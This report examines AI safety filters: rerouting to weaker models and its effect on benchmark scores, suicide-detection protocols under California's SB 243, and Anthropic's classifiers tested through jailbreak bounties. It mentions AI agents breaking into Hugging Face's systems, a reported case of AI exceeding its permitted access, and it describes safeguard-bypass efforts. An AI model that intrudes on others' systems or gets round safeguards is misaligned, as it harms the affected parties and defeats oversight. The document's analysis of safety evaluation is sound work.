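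Potash replaced the blocked paragraphs for the affected models only, and recorded the change for each game. The design had called for all six models to play with exactly the same documents, and after the replacements they no longer did. Three paragraphs in 1,024 are probably too few to affect who won.

Ignoring the cause of the refusals would have distorted the results far more. Kimi K3 came first, with 56 wins in 68 games. If Potash had counted the refused games as losses, Kimi K3 would have had 47 or 48 wins and come fourth.

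The losses would also have been more common with larger sets of paragraphs. If 3 paragraphs in 1,024 trigger a filter, a random set of 16 has about a 5% chance of containing one, and a random set of 1,024 has about a 95% chance. Potash was varying the number of paragraphs, so a reader would have mistaken the filter's effect for Kimi K3's inability to cope with long texts.

### When a weaker model answers

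A researcher who gets an error message knows that something went wrong. Instead of returning an error, some providers pass a flagged request to a weaker model, which sends back an ordinary answer.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) presented GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's most capable model for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity and reroute high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of requests, but warned that it could include legitimate security work and even requests unrelated to security.

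The request logs show which model answered. When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of its command-line program displayed notices on the screen, and other programs were to follow within days. A researcher who didn't read the logs could have attributed GPT-5.2's answers to GPT-5.3-Codex.

At first, OpenAI applied the checks largely to whole accounts, but it planned to apply them to individual requests in most cases. With an account-level check, a security test might affect the answers to a colleague's unrelated questions from the same account. For some later models, OpenAI describes a cruder measure that temporarily withdraws access and returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which a researcher can't mistake for an answer.

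The effect on a score is easy to calculate:

reported score = (1 − share rerouted) × stronger model's score + share rerouted × weaker model's score

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a filter sends 10 of them to a weaker model. The stronger model would get 80% right on any part of the test, and the weaker one gets 40%. The reported score is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. Other ways of treating the ten questions give other scores:

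| What the researcher does with the 10 rerouted questions | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Counts the weaker model's answers | 76% |
| Counts them as failures | 72% |
| Leaves them out | 80% |

A rival model that scores 78% would win under the first two methods and lose under the third.

Leaving out the ten questions gives the right answer here only because they are as hard as the rest. If the stronger model would have got only five of them right, its 80% on the whole test would mean about 83% on the other 90 questions, so leaving the ten out would overstate its score.

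### What "with fallback" means in a ranking

Evaluators faced this choice in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that checked prompts for dangerous topics. In Anthropic's own programs, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts. Evaluators who used the API got a refusal for flagged prompts unless they turned on a "fallback" that sent those prompts to Opus 4.8.

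Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8 when it tested Fable 5. Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index, and the score of 64.9 that the company published for Fable 5 includes those answers. The company reports a rate of 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has many science questions, but only 2% on a test of office work.

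In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output in its test of the next version, Fable 5.1. This figure is a share of the text produced, while the earlier one was a share of tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that the filter became half as strict. The company now adds "Default Fallback" to the model's name, as in its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*. Readers can tell from the label that the score belongs to a combination of models, but they still need the fallback rate to judge how much that matters.

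Vals AI, another evaluator, published scores both with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, compares them. The two scores on the overall index were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with the fallback, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. About two in five of the correct answers behind the higher score therefore came from Opus 4.8, the fallback model.

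Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows. The higher score is more useful to a customer who will also have the fallback turned on. A researcher who wants to know whether Fable 5 could help with something dangerous has a harder problem, because the filter triggers on exactly those questions and the answers come from Opus 4.8. Only testers for whom the developer turns the filter off can measure how Fable 5 itself would answer them.

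Publishing both scores and the number of affected tasks lets readers calculate the success rates with and without fallback models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives these figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with fallback models, or 227 of 267 tasks. If the 23 tasks they helped with count as failures, it scored 79.03%, or 211 tasks. The fallback models helped to complete 16 of their 23 tasks (70%), while Fable 5.1 on its own completed 211 of the other 244 (86%). The gap doesn't prove the fallback models were weaker, since the flagged tasks may have been harder.

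The filter can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and brought it back with an additional cybersecurity classifier, which flagged more harmless programming requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model's score on a software engineering test was 54.8%, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Scores on professional work outside programming hardly changed, which supports Mercor's view that the classifier was responsible. Anyone comparing the two software scores without knowing about the classifier would think the model had become worse at programming.

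Refusals don't always come at the start, either. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, by the biology software company LatchBio, describes several benchmarks on which most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. Some of the tasks were benign. An evaluator who saves only final answers might record a late refusal as a failure of reasoning.

### What a paper needs to record

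A reader can interpret a result that passed through somebody else's detector if the paper states:

- the exact version of the model, and of the detector if the provider publishes one
- the dates of the test
- any threshold that turned a score into "toxic" or "not toxic"
- how many items the provider refused, on which subjects, and whether the refusal came before or during the work
- how many items another model answered, which model it was, and whether the evidence was a notice or a log
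- how the researcher scored the refused and rerouted items

For the invented test above, a sufficient entry might read: "We tested model A, version 2, on 3–5 March. There were no refusals. According to the logs, model B answered 10 of the 100 questions, all on chemistry. The score was 76% including those answers and 80% on the other 90 questions."

The date stands in for a version number that the provider doesn't publish. Readers can see from the dates that two results may not be comparable, but not whether the detector changed in between. Researchers can check for changes by saving their outputs and repeating a fixed set of questions while the service still exists.

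Providers could make this much easier by numbering the versions of their filters. An evader would learn from a new number only that something had changed, while a researcher would gain far more from it. Deciding whether to notify users when their requests are rerouted is harder. Someone probing the filter could learn from these notices exactly which requests it caught, and the same feedback made spam filters easier to evade. But without the notices, an evaluator can't know which model's answers the score describes.

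## Suicide and self-harm detection in chatbots: public protocols and test data

Many chatbots check messages for signs that a user may be suicidal or self-harming, and typically show a crisis helpline number when they find any. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

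Most people who write to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm aren't attackers, and they lose little by triggering the filter. The main argument for hiding a filter's patterns, that users will reword their messages to avoid them, therefore needs separate evidence for this kind of filter.

### How chatbots look for signs of a crisis

In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report that all the major AI companies they compared have at least a filter that reacts to words or phrases in a single message. Such a filter will probably flag a student asking how a poet died and miss someone who writes that they have become a burden to everyone. Some developers use classifiers instead, or several detectors together.

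*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one example in detail, the mental health chatbot Ash. A fast classifier first turns each message into a vector and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm. A slower language model then rechecks the flagged messages to remove false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. The model that talks to the user works separately from these checks, and its developer trained it to notice risk and recommend help too.

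Stamatis and colleagues tested this arrangement on 20,000 real conversations. Another language model picked out 800 that might mention suicide or self-harm. The classifier system had caught 456 of these, and clinicians read the other 344. They confirmed that the classifier had missed 80, but the chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of those.

Even if all 456 catches were correct, the classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases among the 800. Nobody looked for cases that both the classifier and the other language model had missed. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's developer. An outsider would have difficulty repeating the audit because it depends on private conversations.

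### Why someone in distress might avoid certain words

People often hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. In two surveys reported in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, about 37% of those who had experienced such thoughts had hidden them from a clinician. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts. In that study, 70% feared practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalization, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.

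Chatbot users can react like the loan applicants who guessed wrong about a hidden rule. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, an interview study of 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health, one man said a message of his was flagged and he didn't understand why. He now avoids such subjects, "because it almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". He may well be avoiding more than he needs to, because he didn't know what had triggered the filter.

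These people are afraid of what happens after a message is flagged, and a company can explain that without revealing its filter patterns. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company, as of early 2026, that reported suicidal users to the police or connected them directly to a person. A user who fears a police visit would benefit from reading this before typing anything.

The circumvention argument does apply to users who want a chatbot's help to hurt themselves. Saltz and Leibowicz mention a writer who, while suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by disguising the purpose of his question. Publishing the exact phrases a filter looks for might make this easier, which is a fair reason to withhold them.

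### What California requires operators to publish

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. An operator may run one only if it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish "details on the protocol" on its website.

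From July 2027 operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online. A report contains:

- how many crisis referrals the operator showed in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from responding with suicidal content

SB 243 doesn't define "details", so an operator can describe its filter in a few general sentences and leave out the sensitive parts. Some laws on the most advanced AI models let companies redact what they publish, but an operator under SB 243 hardly needs that option.

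Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but SB 243 doesn't define the term or require them to publish the evidence. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson counts nearly a dozen states with recent laws that require detection protocols. Several of these laws use the same phrase, while Connecticut's refers to "clinical best practices and expertise". Hanson knows of no highly accurate, widely validated method for predicting suicide or self-harm outside clinical settings, so operators have no approved method to install.

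The number of referrals is a poor guide to how well a filter works. A filter that misses most crises will produce few referrals, which readers could mistake for few crises. A high number could mean many people in danger or many false alarms. SB 243 limits the report to the listed items, so an operator that wanted the state to know what share of crises its filter catches would have to publish that figure elsewhere.

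An earlier version of the bill would have given the public a better check. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required regular audits of operators by an independent third party. An auditor could have tested a filter without publishing its patterns. According to a later Legislature analysis, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result. An injured person can still sue, and a court might order the operator to produce its test results, but only after someone has been hurt.

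### Anthropic's published protocol

Anthropic has published a protocol for suicide and self-harm that begins with a "user safety commitment". The protocol doesn't name SB 243 but uses much of the bill's language, including "evidence-based".

Under the protocol, automated systems in Anthropic's consumer app look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If they find any, the app shows a banner that directs the user to helplines in their region through a partner, ThroughLine. The banner can also appear when someone asks how to help a friend, or is working on fiction with suicide as a major theme. Showing it in those cases makes sense, but it would make Anthropic's referral count hard to compare with that of a company whose filter ignores fiction writing.

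Anthropic says much less about the detection itself. The protocol describes the systems as "regularly evaluated and updated" but doesn't state whether they use word patterns, what level of confidence triggers the banner, how often they are wrong, or what messages Anthropic tested them on. It refers readers to a blog post for the evaluation approach. It also mentions internal procedures for safety concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as user reports, but doesn't explain what Anthropic might do in such a case, which is probably the most important omission for a user afraid of being reported.

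Anthropic could fill most of these gaps without helping anyone evade the filter. Publishing a catch rate of 90%, for instance, wouldn't reveal which words to avoid.

### How Verily tested its filter

Verily, a health technology company owned by Alphabet, has published test results for its private safety filter. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the filter on two sets of messages. The filter is a language model with special instructions. It first decides whether a message indicates a crisis, then names the type of crisis.

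Language models wrote the 1,800 messages in the first set. Half were crisis messages about suicide, self-harm, abuse, neglect, psychosis, eating disorders, substance misuse or violence, or several of these. The rest were ordinary health messages about topics such as appointments and insurance. The second set had 794 messages from a public NVIDIA dataset, half of them crisis messages. Two clinicians labelled each set, and the researchers ran filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA on the same messages.

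| Filter | Catch rate, Verily set | False positives, Verily set | Catch rate, NVIDIA set | False positives, NVIDIA set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 7 of 900 (0.8%) | 98.2% | 56 of 397 (14.1%) |
| OpenAI Omni Moderation | 41.9% | 1 of 900 (0.1%) | 88.2% | 40 of 397 (10.1%) |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 75.9% | 220 of 900 (24.4%) | 90.7% | 45 of 397 (11.3%) |

Verily's filter missed the fewest crises in both sets. The comparison is partly unfair to the other two filters because their developers didn't design them for subjects such as neglect. But Verily's also did best on messages about suicide, catching 94%, compared with 76% for NVIDIA's and 68% for OpenAI's. Verily's filter had to identify the subject as suicide to get credit, while any flag counted for the others.

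The 0.8% false positive rate was measured on insurance questions, which are easy to tell from suicidal messages, so it probably underestimates the rate for a chatbot whose users also talk about grief and sad songs. The rate on the NVIDIA messages was about 18 times as high.

The crisis messages in the first set were also fairly easy. About 91% stated the risk directly, and the two clinicians agreed with a kappa of 0.99 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters who sorted 94 items from chatbot conversations into seven categories reached 0.79. Seven categories leave more room for disagreement than two, and real conversations are probably also less clear.

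Nelson and colleagues list most of the other weaknesses. Every message was in English and stood alone, but safeguards often get worse over a long conversation. Verily paid for the study and employed eight of the nine researchers, including both clinicians who labelled the first set.

### What Verily released

The paper gives the number of errors of each kind, the results for each type of crisis, and a few sample messages. It doesn't include the filter's instructions, and researchers have to ask for the data. An outsider can get NVIDIA's messages and run the OpenAI and NVIDIA filters on them, but can't check Verily's result without access to its filter.

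Nelson and colleagues could have published all 1,800 messages and their labels without revealing how the filter works. Language models wrote the messages, so there was no patient privacy to protect. Other groups have been more open with their test data. ELLIS Alicante's *Mental Health Crisis Benchmark and Response Evaluation Datasets* contains 2,252 examples that anyone can use to test a detector. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, released 300 clinician-reviewed scenarios that it uses to calibrate its chatbot's safeguards. It withheld the safeguards' instructions and the tests aimed at its own models' weaknesses.

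Even if outsiders can run a published test on the live filter, a good score does not establish how often the filter fails on other messages or how many of its flags are right.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a filter catches all 300 crisis messages in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If it misses a share *m* of such messages, the chance that it catches all 300 is:

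(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰

The chance that a filter with a 1% miss rate catches all 300 messages is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A filter with a higher miss rate is even less likely to do so. After a perfect score, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of messages, so supporting a claim of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 messages without a miss.

The bound applies only to messages like those in the test. OpenAI's filter missed 58% of the crisis messages in Verily's set and 12% of those in NVIDIA's, so the miss rate on either set would have been a bad prediction of the rate on the other. If the 300 messages all openly state a wish to die, a perfect score is no evidence that the filter catches messages from people who only hint at it.

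Hints of suicidal thoughts are also hard to put into a test. VERA-MH is an open-source test in which language models play users who disclose suicidal thoughts more or less openly. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated how open these simulated users were. Their ratings matched the intended level in fewer than half of cases, though most mismatches were off by only one level.

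### How many flags are right

Crisis messages are rare in ordinary chatbot use. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is one, which would fit OpenAI's estimate if each person at risk sent one such message among 15 that week. A filter with a 95% catch rate and a 0.5% false positive rate reads a million messages:

- 100 are crisis messages, and the filter flags 95 of them
- 999,900 are not, and the filter flags about 5,000 of them
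- share of flags that are correct = 95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

Under SB 243, an operator whose filter showed a referral for each flag would report about 5,095 referrals, and nobody could tell from that number that only 95 were correct.

Nelson and colleagues made similar projections for Verily's filter. If 2% of messages were crises, 72% of its flags would be correct with the error rates from the first set, but only 12% with those from the second. They conclude that a person should review the flags.

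Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what a flag does. An unneeded banner delays most people by a few seconds. If a flag made the chatbot stop talking, it would wrongly cut off about 50 people for every one correctly flagged, and even the person correctly flagged might be worse off. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) warns that a teenager who opens up for the first time may find a standard helpline message invalidating and be less likely to seek help again. Calling the police because of such a flag would be indefensible. A company that publishes its error rates should therefore also explain what happens to a flagged user.

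### Why some test messages must stay sealed

A developer that has the test messages can raise its filter's score without improving the filter. In the extreme case, it could copy all 900 of Verily's crisis messages into a blocklist and score 100%. It could also raise the score by accident, by training on web pages that include the test messages or by adjusting the filter until it scores well on them.

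NVIDIA had trained its filter on messages from the dataset that supplied the second set, so Nelson and colleagues advise caution about the results. NVIDIA's filter caught more in that set than in Verily's set (91% against 76%). But the difference between the two sets was far larger for OpenAI's filter, which also did better on the second, so perhaps the second set was easier for both.

The usual solution is to divide the test messages at random into two parts. One part is public, so anyone can see what the test covers. An independent organisation keeps the other part secret, runs each filter on it and publishes only the scores. If a filter catches 99% of the public messages and 80% of the secret ones, its developer has probably fitted it to the public messages.

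Sealing brings back some of the problems of a secret blocklist. Outsiders can't see whether the messages are realistic, and they can't correct the labels. Nelson and colleagues could change 55 of the 794 labels in the NVIDIA set, about 7%, because the messages were public. With the original labels, a perfect filter would have scored 93%.

A sealed test is also hard to use on a private filter. If the filter runs on the company's own servers, the tester has to send the sealed messages there, and the company could keep a copy. If the company hands over the filter, it has to trust the tester to keep it secret. The scores also reveal a little about the test, because a company that submits many versions learns which changes help.

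Someone would also have to run the test. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop that prompted Saltz and Leibowicz's primer, including staff from AI companies, broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to grade themselves by their own standards. They suggested that a trusted third party hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers. The same organisation could keep the sealed messages. It would need to replace them regularly because slang changes, and it could publish each batch it retires. Outsiders could then check the labels, though only after companies had used the scores.

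## Anthropic's and OpenAI's unpublished classifiers: bounties and government testers

A sealed test measures how a filter handles messages written in advance. But people who want an AI model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon can keep rewriting a request until it gets through. Anthropic and OpenAI use unpublished classifiers to stop them, and some of the largest safety claims about the companies' models depend on those classifiers. Because outsiders can't examine the classifiers, the companies offer other evidence. Anthropic has paid strangers to attack its classifiers, and both companies have let testers they chose, including government institutes, try models before release.

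### From a written list to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds its classifiers. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The list on chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model then writes requests and answers on the listed subjects, and other programs paraphrase, translate and disguise them to add variety. The developers train a classifier on these examples. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new examples without collecting real ones.

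The 2025 system used one classifier to score the user's message and another to score the model's answer after every token. The second classifier stopped the answer if the score rose above a threshold, but by then some text had already reached the user. In an automated test on about 10,000 attacks, that text was harmful in 1.17% of cases.

Sharma and colleagues print the whole list for chemical weapons. The permitted topics include insider trading and planning an assassination, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons and other safeguards have to handle other crimes. Readers can therefore see what the classifier is for, whereas Stable Diffusion's developers never told the people who built apps on their model what its filter was for.

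Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor to this system. The two papers cover a good deal:

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The list for chemical weapons | The list for all four kinds of weapon |
| Training | The method and its formulas | The training examples |
| Classifiers | Which models Anthropic adapted | The classifiers themselves |
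| Thresholds | How Anthropic chose them | Their values |
| Results | Refusal rates, costs and counts of successful attacks | Most of the attacks |

Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details "to preserve system security". This is a good reason to withhold the classifiers, since an attacker with a copy could test it without limit. It is a weaker reason to withhold the rules, because nearly everyone who wants a nerve agent already knows that Anthropic doesn't want to help, and the rules don't show which wordings the classifiers miss. Readers lose nothing by not having the threshold values, because a score means little without the classifier that produced it.

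### The first paid attack

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty programme run on HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and roughly 183 actively took part. They knew the system's general design but didn't have the classifiers. Anthropic gave them ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single way of asking that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field.

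The researchers first put the questions to a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. A language model turned those answers into a scoring guide, and an answer an attacker obtained counted as "detailed" if it earned at least half the unrestricted model's score.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report succeeded on more than five, and no participant succeeded on more than six by combining reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

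The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours of attacks is the low end of an estimate. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers based it on usage logs and participants' own reports of their hours. Those reports may be too high, so quoting the low end was sensible.

Nine reports with answers to more than six questions may not sound like a success for the defence. Sharma and colleagues reply that making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice has to get all of them right. Suppose there are 50 steps, and a novice with an unrestricted model has a 95% chance at each:

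chance of finishing = 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

With the classifiers in place, they assume that the novice gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, where the chance of success is 50%. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%:

chance of finishing = 0.77⁵⁰ ≈ 2 in a million

The result depends heavily on whether a novice can try again. If a follow-up question after a failure raised the chance of success at each step from 77% to 90%, the chance of finishing would be about 1 in 200. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and concede that real novices can recover from some mistakes. The model supports the claim that partial answers are worth much less than complete ones, but not any particular number.

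### The tested version and the usable one

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. No company could sell a chatbot that refuses so often, as the researchers acknowledge.

They then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a different list of rules that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The bounty participants never attacked this version. The evidence that it works comes from an automated test, in which 86% of attacks succeeded without classifiers and under 5% succeeded with them.

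The paper's two best-known results, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and 0.38% more refusals, come from different systems. The abstract keeps them separate, but quoting them together describes a classifier that nobody tested. The researchers also applied the new method to the rules from the bounty. That version refused about 1.74% of traffic and resisted a sample of the old attacks better than the prototype had, but the attackers had written those attacks for the prototype and had no chance to adapt to the new version.

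Cunningham and colleagues later ran bounties on versions that ordinary users could tolerate. They used eight questions instead of ten and called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of them.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
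| One classifier for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The classifier in the first row has the same two-part design as the 2025 prototype, but with thresholds practical for a business to use. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for it, after an average of 27 hours each, whereas no one had found any for the prototype.

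The last row is the successor that Anthropic calls production-grade. A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes, so running it costs almost nothing. When the probe's score passed a threshold, as happened with about 5.5% of real traffic in December 2025, a larger classifier scored the question and answer together. The final score for those exchanges was:

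final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's classifiers also work in two steps, but OpenAI's first step looks for a topic, such as biology, and Anthropic's looks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

The cost certainly fell, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If the queries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions for the last two trials, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants sample scoring guides, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

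Some users, such as chemistry teachers, can also face a refusal rate much higher than the overall 0.05%, so they would want to know the rate for their subject. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable among harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

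### What a failed attack can show

A single success proves that the filter can be bypassed, but failed attempts are evidence only about people like the testers, with similar time and incentives. The last trial took about 1,736 hours, roughly one person's working year. Many organisations that might want a weapon could put in that much work, and they would have more to gain than a share of $35,000.

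Results for the third system in the table depended on who tested it. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme did, though according to a footnote they needed "substantial effort and automated tools". Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether similar experts tried the production-grade version and failed.

Some features of the bounties made the attackers look more capable than they were. In the first trial, they learned which of their answers passed and could try once more, whereas a real novice often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Sharma and colleagues also think that the most successful participants mainly exploited the scoring method, so some answers that counted would have been of little use. On the other hand, participants in the first trial earned the full reward for answers with half the detail, so they had no financial reason to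 look for anything stronger. In the last two trials, Anthropic added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail.

One report in the first trial initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the software around the classifier, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, so they didn't count it as a failure of the classifier. That is fair if the aim is to measure the classifier, but someone looking for a recipe would still have got the text. Someone had to attack the working system to find this mistake, and publishing the classifier would not have helped.

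A bounty can still support the kind of scientific claim that Carlini and colleagues asked for, one that states the attacker's knowledge and limits. Anthropic's claim would be roughly that people who knew the design but didn't have the classifiers made 198,000 attempts at eight questions and found no universal jailbreak. A new trial could contradict this, but only Anthropic can offer outsiders the same system to attack, and once it updates the classifiers, the old result describes only an earlier version.

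### What the government institutes saw

Government testers can get access that bounty participants don't. In November 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes (now the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) published their first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet they had examined before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software, and tried to get past its safeguards. The model gave "answers that should have been prevented", which they considered consistent with earlier research.

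Sharma and colleagues put their chemical weapons classifiers around the same model. The success rate without classifiers was 86%, which agrees with what the institutes had found. The drop to under 5% with classifiers is Anthropic's own measurement.

The British institute attacked prototypes of the classifiers, and both institutes attacked later versions. Anthropic's researchers thank them in the papers' acknowledgements. But Cunningham and colleagues don't report what either institute found, or which changes between versions resulted from these attacks. They also don't say whether the experts who broke the third system worked for one of the institutes.

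OpenAI gave a similar account in a survey answer printed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It said it had worked with both institutes and with private testers, and had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. The final candidates matter most because Anthropic's prototype and its usable versions performed so differently. OpenAI added that it publishes the testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

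OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists what outside teams examined for GPT-5 with their own methods, including planning laboratory work, hacking and deception. Most of these concern what a model can do or tends to do, but a model may be able to give dangerous help that a classifier would block. To learn how much the classifier contributes, a tester has to run the same attacks with it on and off.

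Anthropic's researchers did this with a sample of prompts from the first bounty:

| Safeguards in place | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Training to refuse | About 14% |
| Training to refuse and input classifier | 2% |
| Training to refuse and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Against these prompts, the model's training to refuse made little difference, and the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers. Someone who could attack only the complete system would have seen 0.5% and might have credited the training. The first row is low because participants trying to get past the safeguards had changed many questions so much that even an unrestricted model didn't give a harmful answer. Anyone with inside access could repeat this experiment, and publishing the four percentages doesn't reveal which wordings the classifiers miss.

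### Who chooses the testers

Critics object that a developer chooses its own evaluators and sets the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

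Evaluators have provided some evidence for this. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

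Published reports can also leave out evidence that readers need. METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. No one else has the data needed to rerun METR's analysis. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it free access to their models.

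Anthropic doesn't dispute this drawback. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes its co-founder Sam McCandlish: "We redacted a lot, and I accept that this makes it harder for others." He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR had described. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more generally that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it shows evaluators the material and lets them publish their conclusions.

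A tester chosen by the developer can still criticize it publicly after seeing unpublished material. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material from Anthropic, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This one case doesn't prove that evaluators are always so frank.

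### Embedded evaluators by the end of November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Neither company had settled what evaluators could publish. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, according to two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

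Anthropic had gone further by the middle of October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

1. The evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. The evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact parts. The evaluator may object to redactions in public.
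3. The evaluator has access like an employee's, and much the same publishing rights as at the second level.

Six METR employees have the third level of access. They have desks, company computers and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings.

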